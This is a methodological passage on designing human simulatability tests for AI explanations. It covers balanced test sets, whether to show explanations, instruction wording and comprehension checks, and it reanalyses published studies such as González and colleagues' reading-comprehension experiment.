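Suppose a participant has s₁ = 0.80 and s₀ = 0.45, and the model is right 81% of the time in ordinary use. Her balanced score is 62.5% and her reweighted score is about 73%. Someone who always gives the true label has a balanced score of 50% and a reweighted score of 81%. The participant does better on the balanced test because she knows something about the model's errors, but she does worse in ordinary use because she sometimes predicts an error where there is none.

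Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Readers can calculate both if a study reports s₁ and s₀ separately. If the researcher has also balanced positive and negative cases, each of the four kinds of item needs its own weight.

Balancing makes s₀ more precise. Thirty-two randomly chosen film reviews would contain about six errors by Hase and Bansal's model, compared with 16 in a balanced set of the same size.

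Reweighting corrects the mix of items, but it can't undo the effect of a balanced set on how participants behave. The previous section showed that a participant's own answer is often her best guess at the output of an accurate model. This reasoning no longer works once she knows that half the outputs are wrong. If she can't tell which ones, she may as well pick items at random and predict an error on them. Then s₁ and s₀ are both about 50%, and so is the reweighted score. In ordinary use, the same person would give her own answers and, if she read carefully, match an 81% accurate model about 81% of the time.

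If participants aren't told the balance, however, those who assume the model is accurate have good reason to give their own answers, even if they could identify some of its errors when prompted to look for them. Researchers who want to measure what participants know about the model's errors should therefore tell them the balance. A separate test with randomly chosen items is a safer way to estimate performance in ordinary use than reweighting.

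Poché and colleagues recommend including extra errors in tests with simulators, arguing that this spreads out the scores and makes them easier to interpret.

### Whether to show explanations during the test

González and colleagues object that the forward test makes the model too hard to learn because it withholds explanations of the test items. This objection has some support, since some students reported that they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples by the time they had to predict.

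Participants also saw only 16 examples. LIME listed five words per review, so they saw weights for at most 80 words, which would not include most of the words in a new review. The income records all use the same variables, so what a participant learns about one record is more likely to apply to the next. This may be why LIME helped with the income records and made little difference with the reviews. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype explanations may help only when people see them next to the input, as in the counterfactual test.

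If participants do see explanations of the test items, however, they may find the answer in them. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to predict the output from the explanation alone, to estimate how often explanations written by people give away the answer. This model succeeded for about 85% of explanations in a set of common-sense questions and about 97% in a set of questions about how one sentence relates to another.

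An explanation can reveal the output without containing any reasons. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a system that learns to explain positive cases with a full stop and negative ones with a comma. Anyone who worked out this code would predict every output correctly without understanding anything about the model.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a machine-learning model to take the participant's place in a forward test. When it received the LIME explanation of each test item, it predicted 94.2% of outputs correctly after 16 training examples and 100% after 100. Without explanations, it reached 82.3% and 85.7%. Chen and colleagues compare these results with Hase and Bansal's, in which LIME also did best. But the students in Hase and Bansal's study did not see explanations of the forward test items,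 and the figures used for the comparison also include counterfactual items. Accuracy of 100% shows that the explanation contains the answer, but it does not show whether the explanation would help someone predict the next output without one.

As a compromise, Hase and colleagues propose showing explanations but separating the items by whether the explanation alone reveals the output. The researcher measures how much the explanations in each group improve accuracy over predictions made from the input alone, then averages the two results, giving each group equal weight. If 90 of 100 explanations reveal the output and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 raise it by 2, the average gain across all items is 18.2 points, and the average of the two groups is 11.

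*Evaluating Explanations* questions whether this averaging solves the problem. In the example, the explanations that reveal the output would still contribute 10 of the 11 points if they consisted entirely of commas and full stops. The method also gives ten items as much weight as the other 90, so the result can be very imprecise.

Another option is the counterfactual test. Participants are told the model's original output, see an explanation of it, and predict the model's output on an edited version of the input. Copying the original output scores only 50%, because the items are balanced so that the edit changes the output half the time. An explanation can therefore reveal the original output without giving away the answer, although it may still give strong hints if the edit is small.

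### Tasks on which people have no useful opinion

A researcher can also choose a task on which participants' own opinions are of little or no use, instead of choosing items on which they disagree with the model. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked participants about recipes and medicines for aliens. Each question was about a different alien, so that participants would not carry over what they had learned about the last one. A dictionary defined every category, such as grains, in case some participants knew more about food than others.

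The explanation was a list of rules. Under one rule, the system recommended dairy or vegetables if the alien was calm, or if it was grumpy and the weather was rainy. In the simulation task, participants read a description of the alien and used the rules to work out what the system would recommend. In a second task they checked a recommendation, and in a third they decided whether a change in the alien's situation would affect it. For these last two tasks, Lage and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false answers so that participants could not do better by favoring one of them.

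Of the 900 people recruited, about 370 met the researchers' criteria, which included answering a set of practice questions correctly. Introducing new concepts into the rules increased response times by up to about 20 seconds, and making the rules longer added about 10. Accuracy showed no clear trend, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

This design prevents participants from relying on prior opinions about the right answer, but it changes what the test measures. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, and the rules contained everything needed to predict the recommendation. As Chen and colleagues point out, studies of this kind measure whether people can understand an explanation and apply it correctly. They can't show whether an explanation helps people predict a complicated model that it only partly describes.

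*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports a later experiment in which participants diagnosed alien patients as healthy or sick. The researchers chose this task over a realistic one, such as predicting house prices, because people vary in how much they know about houses.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, removed the story altogether. They trained models on artificial data with numerical inputs called a, b and so on, then asked 1,000 people to calculate a model's output by hand. Participants followed a diagram for decision trees and filled in the arithmetic step by step for the other models. They then judged what the model would output if one number changed slightly, without writing out the calculation again.

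These models made no errors on their test data, so Slack and colleagues could not select wrong outputs. They balanced the outputs instead. The output was "yes" for half the original inputs and half the altered inputs, and it changed in half the pairs. Random guessing and repeating the first output would both score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 930 people in the analysis.

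| Model | Original input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

Only the neural network's result on altered inputs was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Opinions about the topic can't explain any of these scores, but differences in arithmetic can. Slack and colleagues also acknowledge that data without a topic can't show how well people understand a model in the field where they would use it.

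Researchers can keep a realistic task and replace the category names with neutral ones such as "Class 1", though participants may work out what the names stand for from the examples or explanations. They can also train the model to follow a rule that no reader would use, as González and colleagues did.

Arora and colleagues used a realistic task that people do badly, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their participants predicted which label a model would give each review. People label such reviews correctly only around 60% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a simple word-based model and 89.8% for BERT, a neural language model. If a participant's errors are unrelated to BERT's, her own answers would match its output on 0.898 × 0.6 + 0.102 × 0.4 = 58% of reviews. She would therefore score only 8 points above guessing by giving her own answers, even if the reviews were not balanced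 by whether the model is right.

People can have firm but mistaken ideas about what a fake review sounds like, so their poor performance at spotting fake reviews doesn't show that they have no preconceptions about the task, as Arora and colleagues argue it does. Participants may still give their own opinions in this test. The task's main advantage is that they gain little by doing so.

The researchers also tried to make the model easier to learn. They gave participants one test review after every two training reviews, so that nobody had to remember a long series of examples. During training, participants could edit a review and watch the output and explanation change. The 173 participants made more than seven edits per review on average. They saw no explanations during the test.

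Even so, no explanation reliably improved their predictions. Average simulation accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 60.5% across the groups, about the level calculated above for people giving their own opinions. A very hard task can also keep scores near this level even when participants have learned something.

An editing task provided evidence that some participants had learned something about the model. Arora and colleagues asked them to reword test reviews so that BERT would change its output, without changing what the review said about the stay. One group had seen lists of the words most strongly associated with each category, taken from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT. This group changed BERT's output on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanations. Yet its simulation accuracy was 55.7%, slightly below the 57.1% of the group without explanations.

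## Wording the instructions and checking that they are understood

If a participant thinks her job is to label the reviews correctly, she will score about 50% on a balanced test set. The researcher may conclude that she doesn't understand the model, when in fact she has misunderstood the instructions.

A designer has to specify in the instructions whose answer participants should give, whether a correct answer earns anything, how often the model is wrong, whether participants may use general knowledge, and whether they may respond "cannot tell".

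Two papers print their instructions in full, and the instructions differ on these points. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants read a yes/no question and a language model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, annotators also read the model's explanation of its first answer and worked out what it implied about the follow-up. Both papers took their starting questions from StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that take several facts to answer, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Both sets of instructions call the model a "robot".

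| | Hong and Roth | *Do Models Explain Themselves?* |
|---|---|---|
| Whose answer | The robot's, even if it seems wrong | The robot's, as its explanation implies |
| Credit for a correct answer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Robot's errors | Possible, but no rate given | Possible, but no rate given |
| General knowledge | Not settled | Allowed for facts missing from the explanation |
| "Cannot tell" | Not allowed | Allowed |

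### Whose answer, and what earns a point

A question such as "Is this review positive or negative?" leaves participants to guess whose answer the researcher wants. "What should the classifier output?" is hardly better, because "should" can refer to either the correct label or the one the classifier is likely to give.

Hong and Roth head one part of their guidelines "Guess the robot's answer, not your own opinion". In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, annotators read that their task is "NOT to annotate the correct answers". Participants could misread either wording. Someone told to set aside her opinion may still give her own answer, "negative", for a plainly hostile review because she sees it as a fact. If the instructions say not to give correct answers, participants may suppose that the robot is usually wrong. Instructions are safer if they mention both opinions and correct answers and add,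 as Hong and Roth do, that participants should predict the robot's answer even when they find it unreasonable.

Neither set of instructions covers what happens when a participant gives the correct answer and the robot gives the other one. The annotators in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* were paid roughly $18 an hour through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Much of the work there is labelling data, and the client wants the correct label. A worker who understands the word "guess" may still give the correct answer because she worries that the client will otherwise reject her work. Feedback such as "You got 12 answers correct" would add to the confusion. The researcher can prevent this by stating that a prediction earns a point only if it matches the model's output, so the correct label earns nothing when the model gives the other one.

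### How often the model is wrong

Two participants who know the same things about a model can make opposite predictions if they disagree about how often it is wrong. Suppose both have noticed that the film-review classifier has trouble with sarcasm. Sarcasm appears in 60% of the reviews it gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right, so sarcasm is three times as common among the errors.

Suppose two participants both know that sarcasm triples the odds of a classifier error. The first assumes that the classifier is wrong on 15% of the test reviews. For a sarcastic review, she calculates the odds of an error as 3 × 15/85, or about 0.53, which is a probability of 35%. She predicts that the classifier is right, so her prediction is the same as her own answer. The second knows that the test set is balanced so that the classifier is wrong on half the reviews. He calculates odds of 3 to 1, a probability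 of 75%, and predicts the wrong label. If the instructions don't give the error rate, the researcher will wrongly conclude that only the second participant knows how sarcasm affects the classifier.

Hong and Roth warn participants that the robot may be wrong but don't say how often, whereas Hase and Bansal give an error rate. The instructions should state the model's error rate on the test items, which is much higher than its usual error rate when the test set is balanced.

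### General knowledge and "cannot tell"

Participants can't do these tasks without some general knowledge. Even the film-review test requires them to know that people who leave a film early have usually disliked it. If the researcher doesn't say which knowledge participants may use, they will decide for themselves, and their scores will partly reflect those decisions.

Hong and Roth tell participants to base their guess on the starter question, the robot's answer and, in the second phase, its explanation. But one of their examples of a good written reason also relies on the participant's own knowledge of Brazil. The robot has explained that people in Brazil do not commonly speak Chinese, and the participant sensibly predicts that it will answer "yes" when asked about Portuguese. Under the rules in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, an annotator would probably have to mark the explanation as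 unhelpful for this follow-up. In a similar example in that paper, a robot has explained that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar, and the researchers do not count this as helpful for a question about palm trees.

The two papers also differ on what people should do when they have no basis for a prediction. Hong and Roth require a "yes" or "no" every time, so participants who can't predict the answer guess, choose the lowest confidence rating, and write that they guessed. In the other paper, annotators can choose "Not Helpful", and the researchers leave that question out of the accuracy figure.

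If the score leaves out skipped questions, a cautious participant can look better informed than one who guesses. Suppose two participants each have good evidence about 60 of 100 outputs and predict 54 of those correctly. The first marks the remaining 40 as "cannot tell" and scores 54 out of 60, or 90%. The second guesses at random on those 40, gets 20 right, and scores 74%. If the second participant instead gives her own answers to those 40, and 34 match the model's, she scores 88% without knowing any more about the model.

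Hong and Roth's arrangement preserves more information, because the researcher can calculate accuracy both with and without the declared guesses. It still depends on participants recognising that they are guessing. Someone who assumes the model agrees with her will feel confident and won't report a guess.

### Hong and Roth's study with 28 volunteers

The participants were students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, with a good command of English. Most used language models often, but only two said they knew explainable AI in depth. Participants could ask questions before and during the study.

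Hong and Roth took 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and wrote or generated seven follow-ups to each, using a different method for each follow-up. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted the answer to the follow-up and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they could also see GPT-4's explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, based on 100 questions of each type.

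| How the follow-up was made | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Generated by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Generated by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| An assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| Background facts added | 76 | 82 |
| A key term replaced by a related one | 76 | 80 |
| A quantity word changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82 | 84 |
| Overall | 61.4 | 63.4 |

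Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve accuracy is too strong for their human participants. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points on 700 questions, or about 14 answers, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points if the responses are treated as independent. No group repeated the task without explanations, so practice could also account for a small gain. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, even though their accuracy hardly improved.

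The result for reversed assumptions is the most interesting for judging whether people give their own answers. In one item, the robot has said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asks whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. Most people would probably say yes. Participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups of this type correctly only 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They must therefore have shared some expectation that GPT-4 often didn't meet.

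Participants may have given their own answers despite the instruction. But the guidelines also list typical ways of reasoning, including the idea that opposite conditions lead to an opposite answer. A participant who followed that advice would have made the same predictions as one who gave her own opinion. Hong and Roth did not record participants' own answers, so the two explanations can't be separated. A study of how people predict a model's outputs should avoid suggesting a method in the instructions.

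The guidelines also misdescribe the explanation. The overview calls it the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but in the sample screen it concerns the original question. The explanation of the Oscars answer, for example, ends with "So the answer is no". A participant who took the overview literally would confidently copy that "no" as the answer to the follow-up. There is no way to tell whether anyone did, but a comprehension question about the explanation would have caught this misreading.

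### What the written reasons show

Hong and Roth describe four patterns in participants' reasons, with an example of each:

- The explanation contains a criterion that applies to the follow-up. One participant read that free school lunches go to eligible students, and inferred that the robot would think few students are guaranteed lunch.
- The follow-up is nearly the same as the original question. Participants had already predicted the same answer again, and the explanation only confirmed it.
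- The follow-up changes a condition that the explanation doesn't cover. One participant wrote that they were not sure whether the robot would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800.
- The explanation contains a persuasive detail that has no bearing on the model's answer. A participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the robot would judge police officers' work dangerous. In cases like this, some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

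Explanations help in only the first of these patterns. Hong and Roth chose the examples to illustrate their results and do not report how often each pattern occurred, so the reasons can't show how many predictions an explanation improved.

The reasons participants write also can't show how often people gave their own opinion. Under the guidelines, participants should focus on how they inferred the robot's behaviour, and "I think the correct answer is yes" is an example of a less useful reason. Someone who had answered from her own opinion would know not to write that down. The advice produces more informative reasons, but it also hides the behaviour the researcher needs to detect. A neutral question, such as "What made you choose this answer?", would leave participants free to say that they gave their own opinion.

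### Asking what the explanation implies

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tried to make the task less subjective by turning it into a question of logic. In its simplest example, the robot is asked "Can sparrows fly?" It answers "yes" and explains that all birds can fly. The follow-up question is "Can penguins fly?" Penguins can't fly, but they are birds, so the annotator should predict that the robot will answer "yes".

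Annotators work in two steps. They first judge whether the robot's answer and explanation directly help with the follow-up. If not, they choose "Not Helpful". If so, they predict "yes" or "no" according to two rules:

1. They keep to the robot's claims, even if these are wrong.
2. They assume that the robot is right about any fact the explanation leaves out, and may look that fact up.

The second rule covers cases like the following. The robot has explained that Olympus Mons, a mountain on Mars, is about 22 kilometres tall and would therefore stick out of the Mariana Trench. The follow-up asks whether the mountain would stick out of the Japan Trench. The annotator looks up that trench's depth, which is about 8 kilometres, and predicts "yes".

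The rule can fail if the model gets a relevant fact wrong. Suppose its explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, and the follow-up question is about pigs. An annotator who knows that pigs are omnivores should predict "yes", but if the model classifies pigs as herbivores, it may output "no" without contradicting its explanation. The researchers accept this because testing the model on the facts behind every follow-up would take too long.

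Annotators still disagreed about which follow-ups an explanation helps with. One robot compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which lives longer. Some thought this was enough to predict its answer about turtles and sharks, since it would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought it was not, because the explanation didn't include the lifespans of turtles or sharks.

Three people annotated each follow-up. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.504 for the StrategyQA questions and only 0.265 for a second task, in which the robot chose the more helpful of two replies to an online post. All of these annotators had passed an entrance exam, so failure to read the instructions is unlikely to be the only cause of the low agreement.

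### What the entailment method found

The main measure is precision, which is simulation accuracy on the follow-ups that annotators did not mark as unhelpful. Excluding the unhelpful ones left about 59% of the StrategyQA follow-ups, on which precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model gave its explanation before or after its answer.

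In a typical failure, GPT-4 said that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. An annotator would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it would be.

People's ratings of how well an explanation justified the answer had almost no correlation with the explanation's precision (0.01 to 0.02). The 2024 version of *Do Models Explain Themselves?* adds a human comparison, in which annotators wrote explanations and then answered follow-up questions themselves. Their precision was 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions.

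The average precision across the models and types of explanation was 79.8%, but an annotator might have scored almost as high by ignoring every explanation and giving the correct answer. On average, the models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If they did equally well on the follow-ups, such an annotator would have matched about 76% of the outputs.

Another result is better evidence that annotators used the explanations. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. Precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%. If annotators had been giving the correct answers regardless of the explanation, precision should have changed much less. The comparison isn't perfect, because the follow-ups were written to suit each explanation and therefore differed between the two conditions. But a fall of 45 points suggests that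 most annotators followed the rule to keep to the robot's claims, even when they could tell the claims were false.

This method measures what an explanation implies, which can differ from what people expect the model to do. An annotator who has used GPT-4 a great deal may suspect that it will answer "no" about pork belly, but she must still predict "yes" because the explanation implies it. If GPT-4 does answer "no", she will be marked wrong, although she understood the model better than someone who believed the explanation. The second task's instructions state the rule explicitly, asking annotators to guess what the robot will choose "if it is consistent with its explanation".

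The method also has no round without explanations, so the precision figures can't show how much people learned from the explanations. It suits researchers who want to know whether a model's explanations are consistent with its behaviour. To find out whether people can predict the model, researchers have to ask them what they actually expect it to do and accept that their own opinions may influence those expectations.

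### Checking that participants have understood

The penguin example teaches the task well because the robot is plainly wrong and participants have to follow it anyway. But participants see the solution along with the question, so the example doesn't test whether they have understood the task. To test that, the researcher needs practice items that participants answer themselves.

The annotators in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* had to answer at least 9 of 11 exam questions correctly before starting. If the robot's claims contradict common knowledge in only two of the questions, someone who always gives the true answer instead of predicting the robot's could get both wrong and still pass. Researchers should therefore require participants to answer all such questions correctly, whatever their total score.

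A direct question such as "Whose answer should you give?" is easy to include, but people can answer it by recognising a phrase from the instructions. A stronger test is to describe a made-up classifier that follows a simple rule, then ask for its output on reviews where the rule gives an absurd result. Participants have all the information they need about the classifier, so those who fail have misread the task, have not paid attention, or are unwilling to give an answer they think is wrong.

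Passing the check is less informative, because it shows only that a participant can set her opinion aside when she has a rule to follow. In the real test she has no such rule, and may go back to her own opinion to save effort or because it is her best guess at the model's output. Repeating a check item halfway through would at least show whether she still remembers the task.

Strict checks can also exclude many people. In the experiment with alien recipes, fewer than half of the recruits met the criteria. Those who pass may be better at reasoning than those who fail, so the results may not apply to everyone. The researcher should run the check before assigning people to groups. Otherwise, a confusing explanation could lead to more exclusions from one group than another, which would make the comparison between explanations unfair.

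Four of the six participants in the simulation test in *InterroLang* had co-written the paper. They needed no comprehension check, but their accuracy of 84% to 95% is a poor guide to how well newcomers would do with the same instructions.

### An instruction for the film-review classifier

The following draft settles all five points for a balanced test set:

> A computer program has labelled some film reviews as positive or negative. In this test, its label is right for half the reviews and wrong for the other half. For each review, choose the label you think the program gave, even if you think that label is wrong. You score a point only if your choice matches the program's label, so the right label scores nothing if the program gave the other one. You may use anything you know about films, language or the program. Choose a label for every review, and tick "I was guessing" if you have no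 idea.

The check comes next. It uses a different program so that participants don't mistake its rule for a clue about the real one: "For practice, imagine a simple program that labels a review positive if the review contains the word 'funny' and negative if it does not. Which label does it give to each of these reviews?"

| Practice review | What most people would think | Practice program's label |
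|---|---|---|
| "The only funny thing about this film is the ticket price." | Negative | Positive |
| "A beautiful film that moved me to tears." | Positive | Negative |
| "A warm and funny story with a great cast." | Positive | Positive |
| "Dull, badly acted and far too long." | Negative | Negative |

Participants should have to get all four right. Someone who gives her own opinion will get the first two wrong. The last two are there to catch people who think they should always give the opposite of their own opinion. A participant guessing at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing.

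### Testing one wording against another

The reasons given here for preferring one wording to another are mostly arguments, with little experimental evidence. Hong and Roth gave all their participants the same guidelines, and the annotators in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* received the same instructions for a given task, so neither study tested the effect of wording. Comparing the two papers doesn't isolate that effect either, because they also differ in who took part, what participants saw and which responses they could give. The experiments on syllogisms did compare instructions, but they are only indirect evidence about simulation tests.

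Without a randomised comparison, it is unclear how much it helps to warn people against giving their own opinion, or whether a practice item alone would work as well. Telling people the model's error rate might make them predict errors at random.

A fairly small experiment could answer these questions. The researcher would randomly assign people to different wordings, give them all the same items, and record their own answers. She would then measure the share of conflict items on which each person predicts their own answer. If that share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across people, about 63 people per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two wordings at the 5% significance level.

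## Whether instruction, feedback and pay are enough

A participant who has read clear instructions and passed a comprehension check knows that she should predict the model's output. She may still have no idea what it will be, or see no reason to work it out. Researchers can show her the model's output after each prediction so that she can learn from it, and pay her for each match to give her a reason to try.

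In the reading-comprehension experiment mentioned earlier, González and colleagues combined an explicit instruction with feedback on every item.

### Predicting a model that follows an absurd rule

Participants read a question and a short Wikipedia passage, then marked the words in the passage that they thought the model would choose. One question, which ended with the word "recorded", was about when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded. The correct answer was "9th century". One model, here called the odd model, was trained to choose the first occurrence of the question's last word, so its answer was "recorded".

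The researchers told participants that the task was "not to provide the right answer, but to guess the answer the system provided", but didn't tell them how often the model was wrong. After marking an answer, participants pressed a button that locked it and displayed the model's output. Each participant made 35 predictions and received a flat $5.25 for about 20 minutes' work.

There were 12 conditions, with different people in each. They combined three choices:

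- The model was either the odd one, which was right on about 15% of questions, or an accurate one, which was right on about 75%.
- The passages were either the originals or versions with distractor sentences, which mislead reading-comprehension models but not people.
- Participants saw either no highlights or highlights from one of two explanation methods. The gradient method scores each word by how strongly a small change to it would affect the model's choice. Integrated gradients adds up this effect over a series of steps from a reference input to the real one. Both displays highlighted the ten top-scoring words for the start and the end of the model's answer.

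The study had 123 people, with only about ten in each condition, who made about 4,300 predictions on the same 120 questions. With highlights, accuracy rose after about 15 questions, so González and colleagues treated each person's first 15 predictions as training and left them out of the main results. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of the remaining predictions that matched the model, and the second is the percentage that matched the correct answer. A prediction that matches the model counts towards both when the model is right.

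| Model and passages | No highlights | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd model, original | 16 / 48 | 69 / 6 | 58 / 22 |
| Odd model, distractors | 12 / 34 | 72 / 15 | 63 / 18 |
| Accurate model, original | 45 / 46 | 79 / 81 | 84 / 88 |
| Accurate model, distractors | 38 / 48 | 49 / 60 | 52 / 35 |

The distractor sentences made the accurate model less accurate and harder for people to predict. The predictions of those who saw gradient highlights matched the correct answer on 60% of items and the model's on only 49%, so they gave the correct answer when the model had not on at least 11% of items. González and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were relying on their own beliefs.

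### Items the odd model got wrong

The most informative items are the 85% or so that the odd model got wrong. González and colleagues don't report these separately, but their totals can be used to put bounds on what participants did. These bounds are approximate because the 15% figure covers all 120 questions, not just the predictions that remained after the exclusion.

Without highlights, 16% of all predictions matched the odd model. The model got 85% of items wrong, so even if every match was on one of those items, participants matched at most 19% of its wrong answers (16/85).

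With gradient highlights, 69% of participants' predictions matched the model's answers. The model got 15% of items right, so those items account for at most 15 of the 69 points. At least 54 points therefore come from the 85% of items it got wrong, which means participants matched at least 64% of its wrong answers.

The second limit can be tightened to 74%. A match on an item the model got right is also a correct answer, and these participants answered correctly only 6% of the time. At most 6 percentage points of the match rate can therefore come from such items, which leaves 63 out of 85. But if participants had matched the model equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have answered about 10% of items correctly, not 6%. The 15% figure may therefore be a little too high for these predictions, so 64% is the safer limit.

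### Ignorance or disobedience

Without highlights, participants gave the correct answer three times as often as the odd model's answer, although the researchers had told them that this was not the task. González and colleagues attribute this to belief bias. But participants may have given the correct answer because they had not found the rule and had no better guess.

Giving the correct answer is then reasonable by the best-guess argument, even though the model is usually wrong. The correct answer has about a 15% chance of being the model's answer, and without some clue to the rule, no other choice in a 100-word passage has a better chance.

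But participants weren't simply answering the questions either. At least 36% of their predictions for the odd model matched neither its output nor the correct answer. When they predicted the accurate model's output without highlights, they matched it on only 45% of items, although giving the correct answer every time would have matched it on about 75%.

González and colleagues also published the scores for all 35 predictions. Comparing these with the main results gives a rough estimate of how participants did on the first 15. The table is for the original passages and again shows how often predictions matched the model's answer, then how often they matched the correct answer. Rounding alone could shift the estimates by about 2 points.

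| Model and highlights | First 15 predictions (estimated) | Last 20 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Odd model, none | 11 / 57 | 16 / 48 |
| Odd model, gradients | 57 / 13 | 69 / 6 |
| Odd model, integrated gradients | 2 / 52 | 58 / 22 |
| Accurate model, none | 64 / 74 | 45 / 46 |
| Accurate model, gradients | 86 / 88 | 79 / 81 |
| Accurate model, integrated gradients | 54 / 60 | 84 / 88 |

At first, people who saw integrated gradients for the odd model gave the correct answer about half the time, much like those who saw no highlights. Later they mostly gave the model's answer. The instruction had not changed, so they can't have been refusing to follow it at first. They seem to have needed time to learn what the model did, or at least how to use the highlights.

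With the accurate model and no highlights, participants gave the correct answer on about 74% of the first 15 items but only 46% of the rest, and they also matched the model less often on the later items. González and colleagues suggest that people who have seen the model make some errors come to expect more without knowing where they will occur. Participants who then guess where the errors are lose more matches than they gain. Loss of interest could also explain the decline.

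These results suggest that the low score for the odd model is due more to participants not knowing its rule than to their disobeying the instructions. Researchers could test this by explaining the rule to another group. If those participants still gave the correct answer instead of the model's on many items, misreading the instructions or being unwilling to follow them would be a better explanation.

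The experiment can't measure how much the instruction helped, because every participant received it. People might have given the correct answer as often, or more often, without it.

### Whether the highlights gave the answer away

The highlights may have improved scores without teaching anyone the rule. The odd model's answer was usually a single word, and the method scored words by their effect on where that answer started and ended. If the answer was among the highlighted words, a participant could choose from about ten words instead of searching the whole passage. González and colleagues argue that highlighting only ten words keeps an explanation from giving too much away, but it may not do so when the answer is a single word.

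Participants who saw integrated gradients had a slow start, which shows that this display didn't make the answer obvious. But they may have used the feedback to learn a trick for reading the display. By the last 20 items they were taking 17 seconds per question, half as long as people without highlights, which would fit this explanation. People who saw gradient highlights took 33 seconds, about the same as those without highlights, and matched the model more often.

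A researcher can rule out this shortcut by removing the highlights before the test. Colin and colleagues did so with a model that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but classified the pictures by their background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied pictures with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new ones. The researchers withheld the true labels during training because they thought the labels could bias participants. Each condition had 30 people, who completed three sessions.

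People who had studied the pictures without explanations predicted between 56% and 66% of outputs correctly. Those who had also seen Grad-CAM heat maps, which mark the regions that most affected the output, predicted between 78% and 86%. A control group, whose heat maps marked eye-catching regions and contained no information about the model, scored between 53% and 61%. Since nobody saw a heat map during the test, the Grad-CAM group must have learned something about the model that also applied to new pictures.

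The same procedure failed on a set of everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. Without explanations, participants scored between 59% and 62%. With heat maps, they scored between 50% and 63%, depending on the method and the session.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, kept the highlights in the test but designed the items so that the highlights alone did not reveal the answer. Each item was a curve with either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) hidden among random rises and falls of similar size. The highlight marked where to look, and the participant had to identify the shape there. The researchers generated the classifications themselves and presented them as an AI's.

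All 200 participants passed a comprehension check, and none could have had an opinion about which class a curve belonged to. They made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without. The table shows average accuracy on the 20 without feedback, where chance is 50%.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

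Even with perfectly placed highlights, many participants stayed near 50% while others scored very well. Feedback can therefore fail even when participants understand the task and have no opinions that would interfere. This supports the view that people who failed to match the odd model may simply not have worked out how it behaved.

When Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI was using, some who predicted its classifications accurately described the wrong one. So a score of 69% with gradient highlights doesn't show that people knew the odd model's rule. González and colleagues could have checked by asking their participants to state it.

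### Why the ranking of the two methods reversed

On the original passages, people predicted the accurate model better with integrated gradients (84%) than with gradients (79%). For the odd model, they did better with gradients (69%) than with integrated gradients (58%). A researcher who tested only the accurate model would have recommended integrated gradients.

González and colleagues attribute the reversal to belief bias. Participants can use their own answers to predict the accurate model, so an explanation that leads them to the correct answer will seem helpful even if it reveals little about the model. With the odd model, an explanation helps only if it moves participants away from the correct answer.

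This reasoning is sound, but the reversal is less certain. Each condition has only about 200 predictions after the exclusion. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two methods would be about 4 points for the accurate model. It is larger because each person made 20 predictions, so integrated gradients' 5-point lead on that model could easily be due to chance. González and colleagues report that the opposite gap of 11 points, for the odd model, is statistically significant.

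The reversal also depends on leaving out the first 15 predictions, as the percentages of matches show.

| Predictions included | Model | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | Accurate | 82 | 71 |
| All 35 | Odd | 64 | 34 |
| Last 20 | Accurate | 79 | 84 |
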